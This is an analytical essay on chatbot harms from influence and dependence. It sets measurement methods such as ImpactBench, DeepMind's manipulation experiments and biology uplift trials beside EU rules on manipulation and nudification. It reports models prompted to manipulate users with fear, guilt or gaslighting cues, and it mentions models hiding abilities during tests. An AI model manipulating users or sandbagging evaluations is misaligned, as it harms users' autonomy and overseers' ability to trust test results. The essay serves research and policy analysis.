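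Oberman's measure of disempowerment helps separate the two sides of such cases. It compares what people could have secured alone with what they can secure now whatever the adviser says, then accounts for the help the adviser actually provides. Suppose the woman in case D could once have secured a life worth 100 points on her own. She now relies on the chatbot so much that she could be sure of only 60 if its advice turned bad. Its advice is excellent, and her life is worth 110. She is ten points better off than she would have been alone, but 50 of her points depend on the advice staying good. Pettit would object to that dependence because it gives the company unchecked power over her, though someone who cares only about how her life goes would not.

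This argument is open to the charge of paternalism. People choose chatbots and like the help they get, so critics who call that help harmful seem to claim to know better than the users do. Users gave a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up votes to conversations that could distort their judgement, which lends the charge some support. Sharma and colleagues accept that these ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to let somebody else decide.

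However, people can object to what a company does without objecting to what its customers choose. A law against turning back the odometers on used cars doesn't treat buyers like children. Similarly, a rule against secretly instructing a chatbot to keep couples together would leave women free to stay with their partners, and to ask for arguments for staying.

Users also choose less than the objection suggests. CFG argues that people can lose agency through interactions they freely choose and find satisfying each time. If the woman in case D gives one evening's advice a thumbs-up, that is evidence that she liked the answer, but little evidence of whether she would have agreed to the whole arrangement.

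If she had knowingly agreed to it, like the man who chose an adviser for life, the charge of paternalism would be much stronger. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. So the fourth premise is convincing for deception, hidden steering, and dependence that a company foresaw and its users didn't, but weak for dependence that people knowingly choose.

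Another objection is that nobody can say which preferences are authentic. The woman's parents, her school and several films had shaped her idea of marriage long before she used a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, but they found no clear case of a distorted value judgement. A sceptic could conclude that they were looking for something that can't be found.

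But we can identify clear cases without a complete theory. A doctor can recognise arsenic poisoning without being able to define perfect health. If a user writes that a message she sent on a chatbot's advice "wasn't me", that is some evidence that the message didn't express her values. If an influence also changes the standards by which people judge themselves, however, they may never feel regret, so this kind of evidence may be missing.

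Mitelut and colleagues suggest protecting people's future options, which an observer can count without knowing which preferences are authentic. But they count only options that promote well-being, and someone has to decide which ones do. That decision depends on what people value, which is why losing the ability to leave a marriage matters far more than losing a 40th brand of toothpaste. The authenticity objection therefore limits how far anyone can apply the fourth premise, though it doesn't refute it.

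### Could better rules for outputs be enough?

A chatbot affects its users only through its outputs, so a defender of the content view can argue that good enough rules for outputs would also prevent harmful influence. On this view, if a series of replies makes people dependent, developers should find out what is wrong with those replies and forbid it.

The same reply can be harmless or harmful depending on the user's earlier conversations. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman, "Yes, go and see your sister on Sunday." On the first evening she uses it, this is friendly advice, but on the hundredth it may replace one more decision that she would once have made herself. A rule based only on the text must allow both replies or forbid both. A rule based also on the previous 99 evenings can treat them differently, but it is then a rule about the pattern of use.

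A company could forbid both by requiring every reply to a personal question to help users work out their own answer, so that no series of replies would decide for them. This might prevent the harm in case D, but it would also annoy the much larger number of people who rarely ask such questions and want a direct answer. Output rules can therefore sometimes prevent such harm, but only by making many harmless replies less useful.

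The fifth premise is still too strong. A reviewer can spot some manipulative techniques in a single reply, and more by reading a whole conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests how models behave over several turns. In some of its examples, a model supported the user at first, but made the decision for them after they pressed for a definite answer. A reviewer who reads the whole exchange can also catch an earlier failure when the final reply is careful.

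Longer tests still have limits. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that single-session tests tend to miss regret, hardening beliefs and gradual overreliance. Families of people who came to harm describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely mention a single catastrophic reply.

Oberman proves a stricter result within the model. Checking a chatbot's influence at launch can't guarantee that the influence will stay low, because the conversation itself increases it. A limit that the conversation can't change works better, and wiping the chatbot's memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Both measures also take away useful help. For example, a chatbot whose memory has been wiped can't take into account that the woman's partner has threatened her. Both measures limit how the system works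 over time, which suggests that the alternative to output rules need not involve inspecting users' minds.

### Which premises survive

If "main harm" means the largest total, the argument is unproven. The first premise holds only as a claim about what can happen, and the second only as a claim about how many people chatbots reach. Neither establishes how much worse off people are than they would otherwise have been. If AI use damages people's judgement more than it informs them, the third premise gives a reason to think the total could grow in ways that a count of present harms would miss. The fifth helps explain why such a count might be too low, but an undetected harm may also be small. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment can reasonably give influence a high priority as a risk, as with biological weapons.

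If "main harm" means the deepest wrong, the argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which holds in a narrower form. The premise explains what is wrong with deceiving or secretly steering people better than any list of bad sentences does. This covers case C if somebody slanted the answer on purpose, and case D if the company could see the dependence developing and did nothing. It doesn't explain what is wrong with forging a nude picture or poisoning a reservoir. Influence may therefore be the deepest wrong that chatbots do to their users without being the deepest wrong that AI systems do.

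If "main harm" means the best target for tests and rules, the argument partly undermines its own conclusion, because harms that are harder to detect are also harder to write rules against. The first premise still holds, and so does a weaker version of the fifth, that checks on single outputs miss some of the harm. Together they justify testing longer conversations and regulating features such as memory and training on approval, but they don't justify spending less effort on forged images, which an inspector can find today.

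## How each kind of harm is measured

Testers can measure harm from an AI system in ways that range from scoring single replies to following people for months or years. Methods that look further beyond the output rely less on guesses about how a reply affects people, but they usually cost more and take longer.

The table shows how each method applies to the forged nude (case A), the invented custody rule (case B), the answer that gives a woman only true reasons to stay with her partner (case C), and the nightly advice she comes to depend on (case D).

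| Method | What testers observe | What they must assume | Cases it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reply benchmarks | Replies to a fixed list of prompts | Bad replies do harm, and real users ask similar things | A, and B with the right answer key |
| Simulated conversations | Several turns with an AI playing the user | Real people would behave like the simulated ones | B, C and early signs of D |
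| Experiments with people | What people believe or do after using the system | People behave similarly outside the experiment | B and C |
| Monitoring of real use | Records of actual conversations | The text shows what happened to the user | Some of A, and D if the records are linked |
| Long-term studies | People's decisions and lives over time | People who drop out resemble those who stay | D |

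### Scoring single replies

For case A, a tester could ask an image generator to undress photographs of adults who have agreed to the test, and count how often it refuses. This comes close to measuring the harm itself, because making such a picture of someone who hasn't agreed is already a wrong to them. Case B takes more preparation, because the tester has to think to ask about custody and know the law where the user lives.

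Case C could easily go undetected because every sentence in it is true. Asking the same question a hundred times and counting the reasons given for leaving and for staying would reveal a consistent slant. But someone has to decide what a fair answer contains, and an equal number of reasons on each side would be the wrong standard for a woman whose partner hits her. These methods cannot detect Case D.

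These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that safety scores often rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present general improvement as progress on safety. A model may also hide a dangerous ability during a test. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review of 445 benchmarks, 21.7% of which did not even define what they were supposed to measure.

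### Conversations with simulated users

To test longer exchanges cheaply, researchers have one AI model play the user and another judge the conversation. ImpactBench tests ten models this way on 809 criteria, each describing a behaviour a model should show or avoid. In one scenario, a learner can't choose between a design course and a programming course and asks the model being tested to decide. On the third turn, the simulated learner mentions the enrolment deadline is close. The judge then checks whether the tested model invited the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests.

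Over 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, the models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 53.1% of the time. On criteria about users' agency and purpose, these figures fell to 56.0% and 43.9%. This kind of test is the most likely to detect the early stages of case D, since a model that makes decisions for people under mild pressure will probably do so every evening if asked.

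These figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations thought the simulated user had put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9% of them. Some of the responses counted as failures are also debatable. For example, a person who has thought about a job offer for weeks and begs for a straight answer may be well served by getting one.

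The experts often disagreed. On four criteria that several experts rated, any two of them gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, depending on the criterion. The AI judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, but a majority verdict is an unreliable standard when the experts are so divided. On one set of criteria about intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every conversation in which they were supposed to avoid something. ImpactBench proposes auditing those criteria before blaming the models, which seems wise.

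Even an accurate score would measure only the model's behavior. The creators say that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous, and that six turns are too few to show whether users grow dependent or lose a skill.

Researchers can partly check the results of simulated conversations against the reactions of real people. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings, in simulated conversations with four models from 2024. For most of these behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a single-reply test would have missed them. They then had 1,101 people talk to either a very human-like chatbot or a much less human-like one. People's impressions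 matched the simulated results, which supports using the method to measure how human a chatbot seems, but not whether seeming human harms anyone.

Other simulations have no such check. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, such as suicide or psychosis. The researchers turned these into 2,160 scenarios and tested four models on them. Of the replies that an AI judge rated, it classified 37% as making the user's situation worse.

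Using real cases is a good way to choose what to test, but the researchers wrote the user's messages in advance to follow the stages of a worsening illness, so even an excellent reply couldn't help the simulated user recover. The judge also saw each reply without the earlier conversation. The 37% therefore measures how bad individual replies look in a crisis, and it can't be used to estimate how many people the models would harm.

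Generalising from one kind of simulation to another is also risky. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios. In a sales task, a scripted buyer asked the model five factual questions, and a program compared the answers with the product's true record. In a debate, the model argued for a false claim before simulated jurors. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task.

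The six models were ranked on each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With only six models, rankings can shift a lot by chance, so the correlation for any one pair of tasks means little. But if some models were generally more manipulative than others, the average over all ten pairs should have been well above zero. So a model's honesty about a used car's defects is weak evidence of how it will advise someone about a marriage.

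### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Tests for manipulation can measure propensity, which is how often a model tries to manipulate people, or efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result. The two are easy to confuse. Simulations can measure propensity, but measuring efficacy requires real participants.

In their study of harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured both. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

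- One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards a particular view using specific manipulative techniques.
- Another group talked to the same model with the same kind of covert goal, but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told this version not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The comparison group read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

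The covert-goal version closely resembles case C when a charity has secretly told the chatbot to keep couples together.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars or pounds (180 rupees in India). In finance, they could invest a bonus, and in health, they could spend part of one on a trial supply of a supplement.

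An AI judge checked every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The participant percentages in this table come from the study's published counts.

| Public policy experiments | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
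| Participants who changed sides, among those who began opposed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Participants whose existing or neutral view became much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Participants who agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Participants who donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The model that was told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbot groups. Both chatbots did better than the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference could be due to chance.

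The chatbot with fewer cues changed about as many minds as the other, but a tester who scored only the outputs would have rated the other three times as dangerous. Scores for outputs therefore can't replace measurements of effects, and a developer who removed most of the cues might barely reduce the chatbot's influence.

The study may have missed a real difference, because its figures for changing sides are compatible with a true gap of up to about nine percentage points. In finance and health, three of the eight comparisons between the chatbots did show a significant difference, and in all three the chatbot told to manipulate had the larger effect. In the health experiments, for example, it got 55% of participants to switch supplements, compared with 41% for the covert-goal version. Nobody counted cues in those experiments, so it is unclear whether cues caused these differences.

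The count of cues is also rough. The AI judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult. Random mistakes would probably shrink the measured gap between 8.8% and 30.3%, so they are unlikely to have created it.

Some cues may backfire. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it blamed a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. But these are only correlations. The chatbot may have appealed to fear because the participant was already resisting.

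Counting manipulative cues is still useful when effects are also measured, because anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it fails needs to know how often a model attempts it. Measures of efficacy also don't separate people who were tricked from people who were persuaded by a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

The setting was artificial too. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and charities, and in the policy experiments they stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look anything up. Participants had only a few dollars at stake. A woman deciding about her marriage would have more reason to resist a slanted answer and could call her sister for advice. But she might also have trusted the chatbot for months, while the participants had just started using it. The experiments can't show which of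 these differences matters more, or how often the model would manipulate people if nobody gave it a covert goal.

The results also don't carry over easily from one country to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested a chatbot only on Americans would know rather little about how it affects people in India.

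### How much a model adds to a misuser's capacity

Testers also need experiments with people to measure content harms that depend on what someone can do with an output, such as instructions for a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues call the ability that a model adds harmful capability uplift and measure it with a ratio:

U = performance of people with the AI system ÷ performance of people without it

If 10% of people complete a task with ordinary tools and 30% complete it when they also have a chatbot, U is 3. People in the comparison group should have search engines and anything else they would normally use. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI system alone, to find out whether the person contributed anything.

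Awkwardly, the ratio U is the same for a rise from one success in a million to five in a million as for a rise from 10% to 50%. If nobody succeeds without the AI system and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the system has created a new capability. But in a small trial, the unaided group could easily have no successes by chance. If 2% of people can do a task unaided, a group of 76 will include none of them about one time in five.

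*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading chatbots without their usual safety filters, while the rest could use only the internet.

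Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That gives a U of 0.79, but with so few successes, the true value could plausibly range from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. Given these results, an increase that large is unlikely for these models and participants, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if the task were making a real weapon.

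Chatbots may have provided a smaller benefit. People with chatbots got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, but they couldn't rule out that chatbots gave no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

In the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The results probably differ partly because laboratory work takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Differences in the two studies' tasks and participants may also have contributed. Still, someone who saw only the written answers would probably have overestimated what these novices could do in a laboratory.

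The laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025, and the models available in late 2026 are much more capable. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that trials can't keep up with new releases. They propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running another trial only when the prediction is worrying. The difference between results at the bench and on the computer suggests that these predictions could be badly wrong until researchers have many more trials to base them on.

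Uplift matters less in case A, though a regulator could use it to measure how many more forged nudes exist because image generators made them easy to produce.

### Comparison groups and consent

A study's result depends heavily on what it compares the AI system with. The cards in the Google DeepMind experiments were one-sided, so the study measured how much more a one-sided conversation influences people than one-sided reading does. The measured effects would probably have been larger if the cards had been balanced.

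The health experiments show how much the comparison group matters. In these experiments, 50% of eligible participants came to hold their existing preference much more strongly after talking to the covert-goal chatbot, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. This doesn't mean the chatbot made people less sure than they would have been if left alone. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that participants found the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. That may be part of why the chatbot looked weak in comparison.

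Comparing a chatbot that has a hidden aim with an honest one isolates the effect of the aim. To find out whether the woman in case C is worse off for having a chatbot at all, researchers would have to compare her with women who asked their friends or nobody. Critics of the influence argument insist on this counterfactual baseline.

Ethics restricts the choice further. Researchers cannot ethically assign women with violent partners at random to a chatbot designed to keep them at home. Vaccaro and colleagues face the same problem with weapons and recommend safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. They would accept a stand-in only after showing that people's results on it predict their results on similar tasks. Researchers must still guess whether those results also predict performance on the dangerous task, because they cannot ethically check.

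Studies of manipulation have an extra difficulty because researchers usually have to hide something from participants. The Google DeepMind researchers told participants in the finance experiments that their task was to test an investment platform. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and afterwards every participant had to watch an explanation and pass a quiz about it. This is probably as careful as such a study can be, but participants still agreed to something other than what happened to them, which is itself a mild form of manipulation.

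Telling participants afterwards that they were manipulated may not undo the influence. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, manipulative replies that appealed to authority had the strongest effects, which were also the slowest to wear off. The sample is small, but researchers who deliberately mislead participants should check later that the effect has gone.

Simulated participants avoid the ethical problem but give less accurate results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with an AI model, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the chatbot told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the covert-goal version. They think the simulated participants probably talked differently from real ones. A safety team that relied on simulations alone would have overestimated the model's propensity to manipulate more than twofold and learned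 nothing about the manipulation's efficacy.

### Looking for rare cases in real use

Companies can also search records of actual conversations. This avoids an artificial setting, but the records may not show what the user did next.

Serious cases are also rare, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as they were for Amazon's filter. Suppose that 0.076% of conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs, as Sharma and colleagues estimated, and that an invented classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations:

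- 760 are severe, and the classifier catches 722 of them.
- 999,240 are not severe, and the classifier flags about 9,992 of them anyway.
- It flags about 10,714 in total, of which 722, or about 7%, are correct.

Someone who took the flags at face value would conclude that 1.07% of conversations were severe, which is 14 times the true rate. An analyst can correct for the classifier's errors, but only if she knows its error rates very precisely. If the classifier wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless conversations and she believes the figure is 1%, her corrected estimate will be 0.18%, more than double the true rate.

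A second classifier with the same error rates could recheck the flagged conversations. If its errors were independent of the first one's, about 87% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two AI models are likely to misclassify some of the same conversations, such as one in which a novelist drafts a character who believes spies are following her.

People could check every flag by reading the conversations, but strangers would then read about 10,000 harmless private exchanges to confirm 722 serious ones. Many would concern illness, sex or marriage, since people are most open to influence on those subjects. A company can reduce the intrusion by having reviewers read a random sample of a few hundred flagged conversations, which is enough to estimate how many flags are correct. It should also sample conversations that the classifier didn't flag, although finding the missed cases this way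 would take an enormous sample.

Privacy is an even greater obstacle in case D. To detect dependence, the company would have to link the woman's chats into a long record of her private life, which would give it more power over her. As a compromise, the company could automatically count simple things, such as how many personal decisions she brings to the chatbot each week and whether she ever disagrees with it. Nobody would have to read her chats, but the counts might suggest dependence when she is only going through a difficult month.

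Monitoring catches only part of the harm in case A, since a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and a generator on the student's own computer leaves no company records. In case B, the false custody rule would be discovered mainly if the woman returned to complain, or if someone checked large numbers of legal answers against the law.

Outsiders rarely have access to the records, and ImpactBench reports that regulators often rely on assessments by the AI companies themselves. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their chat histories, but people who are ashamed of depending on a chatbot may be the least willing to volunteer. A company could also run an outside team's classifier on its records and return only the totals. The team would still need to check a sample of the flags, because the calculation shows that totals are almost useless without reliable error rates.

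### Following people over time

Case D requires a study that lasts as long as the habit takes to form. Researchers could randomly assign new users to an ordinary chatbot or to one that asks for their view before giving advice on personal matters. Every few months, participants would make a decision without a chatbot. The researchers could record whether participants reached a decision, whether they could give their own reasons for it, and whether they still stood by it a month later. None of these measures requires an outsider to know which decision was best.

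Participants drop out of long studies, however, as they did from Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users. If the most dependent users are the ones who drop out, the chatbot will look safer than it is.

Rare harm is also hard to detect in a trial. If it affects one user in a thousand, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would produce about one case on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Researchers could recruit people more likely to be affected, such as those who already ask a chatbot for personal advice every day. That would make harm easier to detect, but the results would no longer describe the average user. They would also need a rule for stopping the trial early if one group was clearly getting worse.

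A developer will probably replace its model before a two-year study of it ends. The results will stay relevant longer if the researchers compare features that persist from one model to the next, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations or whether it was trained on users' approval.

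## What laws and company rules aim at

Lawmakers and companies that want to prevent harm from AI have to decide what their rules should apply to, and the choice depends partly on what an inspector can check. Rules can have five kinds of target, and most laws combine several.

| Target | Example of a rule | What an inspector has to establish | Cases it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Don't generate realistic nudes of people who haven't agreed | What the output shows, and whether the person consented | A |
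| Technique of influence | Don't steer people's decisions by hidden means | How the system influences people | C, if the slant is deliberate or learned |
| Relationship | Respond when a user becomes too reliant on a chatbot | How user and chatbot deal with each other over time | D |
| Result | Compensate people whom the product has injured | That someone suffered harm and the product caused it | Any, if somebody can prove the harm |
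| Provider's process | Assess risks before release and report every year | What the company did and wrote down | Any, but only indirectly |

A relational measure is a rule with the third kind of target, the pattern of dealings between a user and a chatbot.

A law that applies only when a company uses a forbidden technique and also causes serious harm covers fewer cases than a law against just one of the two. A law that applies when a company does either covers more.

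### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

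1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

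The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. It wants the bans read narrowly, on the ground that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

In case C, a chatbot gives a woman only reasons to stay with her partner, all of them true. Suppose a charity runs the chatbot and has secretly told it to keep couples together. The truth of each sentence is not a complete defence, since the European Commission points out that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead because of how it is presented. The charity's instruction could well count as a manipulative technique, and the woman decides differently because of it.

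The fourth condition, significant harm, is harder to meet. The Commission mainly has in mind physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. The loss of an informed choice belongs to the third condition, so it doesn't also count as the significant harm. The charity has probably not broken the law if the woman's marriage is merely dull, but it may have if her partner beats her. A regulator could also argue that some of the thousands of women who get the slanted answer must live with violent men, which makes serious harm likely even if this woman is safe.

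One of the Commission's examples confirms that manipulation alone does not break the ban. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the Commission considers it lawful because it benefits users' health and any discomfort is temporary. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them would object. The Commission says the ban is meant to protect autonomy and well-being, but a company breaks it only if the manipulation is also likely to cause some other harm.

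Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intended, but the guidelines don't require intent. The European Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because those techniques earn good ratings from people during training. If the chatbot in case C had learned from users' ratings to dwell on happy memories, that could count. Incidental behaviour doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions, so an isolated slanted answer would then fall outside the ban.

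The same is probably true of case B, where a chatbot invents a custody rule. The Commission says a system that incidentally makes things up may not be using a deceptive technique, especially if the provider has warned users about the problem, has built in safeguards, and does not offer the system for sensitive purposes such as health or education. A company that sold the same chatbot as a legal adviser for separating parents would have a weaker defence.

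Case D fails the second condition because sensible advice is not a manipulative technique, even if the woman asks for it every evening until she can't decide without it. The ban can cover some slow harms, since the Commission accepts that psychological harm may build up over time. Its example is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. But in that example the app's techniques create the dependence, and the likely result is extreme. The guidelines permit a companion whose human-like design simply makes it more appealing, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

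Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, even without a forbidden technique. Regulators don't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but they still have to show a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. According to the Commission, the relevant situations include extreme poverty, and may include heavy debt or temporary unemployment. They don't include loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. A chatbot that exploits the loneliness of a woman who has just left home could violate only the first ban, unless she also belongs to one of the protected groups.

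In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) criticise laws that rely on fixed categories of this kind. They argue that some vulnerabilities emerge only through continued use, so nobody can fully specify them in advance. The woman in Case D, for example, may have been no more vulnerable than anyone else on the first evening.

Teo and colleagues also think the AI Act is poorly suited to the timing, intentions and relational character of harm from companion chatbots. The guidelines partly address the first two complaints, since they allow for harm that builds up over time and for manipulation that nobody intended. The third is harder to address, because a regulator who finds no manipulative technique and no listed vulnerability can't use either ban, however dependent the user has become.

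### The ban on "nudification" apps

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans on sexual content to Article 5. They took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

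These bans apply even without a manipulative technique, a distorted decision or proof that a particular victim suffered significant harm. In case A, where a student uses an image generator to make a nude of a classmate, an inspector could look at the picture and ask the classmate whether they had agreed to it. The ban on manipulation would not cover this case, because the generator didn't influence any decision the classmate made.

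Still, a forbidden picture doesn't automatically put the company behind the generator in breach. The company breaks the law if it intended the system to make such pictures, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These might include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs or acting on reports of misuse. So although the ban is defined by content, an inspector assessing a general image generator also has to examine the provider's process.

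The ban on using such systems would not cover a student who made the picture privately, because it applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Other laws, including criminal law, would still apply to the student, since the regulation leaves them in place.

A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so under the regulation's preamble, providers of systems meant to produce intimate images should reliably collect that person's consent and be able to prove it. The preamble also excludes from the ban cartoonish bodies, partial nudity that hides the intimate parts, and simple edits to an existing image, such as changing its brightness. Lawmakers could be this precise because they were describing something visible. But these limits also mean that a realistic forgery of the classmate in underwear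 would fall outside the ban, though it might humiliate them almost as much as a nude one.

The preamble lists personal autonomy, dignity and private life among the victims' rights that the ban protects. This supports the view that a forged nude wrongs the classmate partly by taking away a decision about who sees their body. It also makes a law's target poor evidence of what lawmakers thought was the deepest wrong. The EU cited autonomy in support of its bans on both manipulation and forged nudes, but only the manipulation ban requires showing that a person's decision was distorted.

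### Manipulation of whole populations

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with them. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four risks in every case. Three are large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which here means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

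The code regulates the provider's process. A provider has to study the risk, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and show that the model stays within that limit. The code can therefore apply before the harm that Article 5(1)(a) requires has become likely. However, an inspector can't judge the provider's work without agreed methods for measuring manipulation, and a model's score on one task is weak evidence of how it behaves on another.

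The code also leaves much out because of the scale of harm it addresses. A chatbot that secretly steered voters across a country would clearly be relevant, but one woman's dependence on a chatbot's nightly advice would not. Even a hundred million cases like hers would be hard to fit under the code, because nobody would be strategically distorting anything.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's consumer law does not require significant harm, and a proposed replacement for part of it would apply more directly to manipulative design. The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise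 materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar ban already covers online platforms, but the new one would cover every trader with an online interface.

Suppose a companion chatbot plays on a woman's worst memories to keep her from cancelling her subscription. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have to show significant harm, and a few more monthly payments are unlikely to qualify. Article 10 might require only that the design was likely to manipulate her.

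The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly. Its test covers disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A woman leaving home in the middle of the night could meet that description, but the AI Act's second ban would apply only if she belonged to a listed group.

The proposal's main limit is that it covers only commercial practices between businesses and consumers. It could protect the woman's decision about her subscription, but probably not her decision about her marriage if the influence came from a charity that sells nothing.

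It may also do little for Alice, who buys concert tickets after an algorithm shows her an advertisement when she feels insecure. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses specially protected data such as health information. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it. Alice is an adult, so she would have to rely on the general ban on manipulative interfaces.

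Critics welcome parts of the proposal but doubt that it goes far enough. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, but she thinks the proposal leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) ask in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* whether it would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. Agents that shop for their users pose an unusual problem because a seller could manipulate the purchase without influencing any human being.

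The European Parliament and member state governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If they adopt it, it would apply 12 months after it enters into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that the Commission handles itself.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Several deaths linked to chatbots, some of them of teenagers, led to unusually quick regulation in 2025. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compare laws in California and New York, an Australian industry code that a regulator can enforce, and the measures that OpenAI adopted voluntarily. They sort the rules into three groups:

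- "Locks and blocks" keep certain people, usually children, away from a service, or stop it from producing harmful outputs.
- Relational measures deal with unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots.
- Accountability measures make providers answer to users, regulators or courts.

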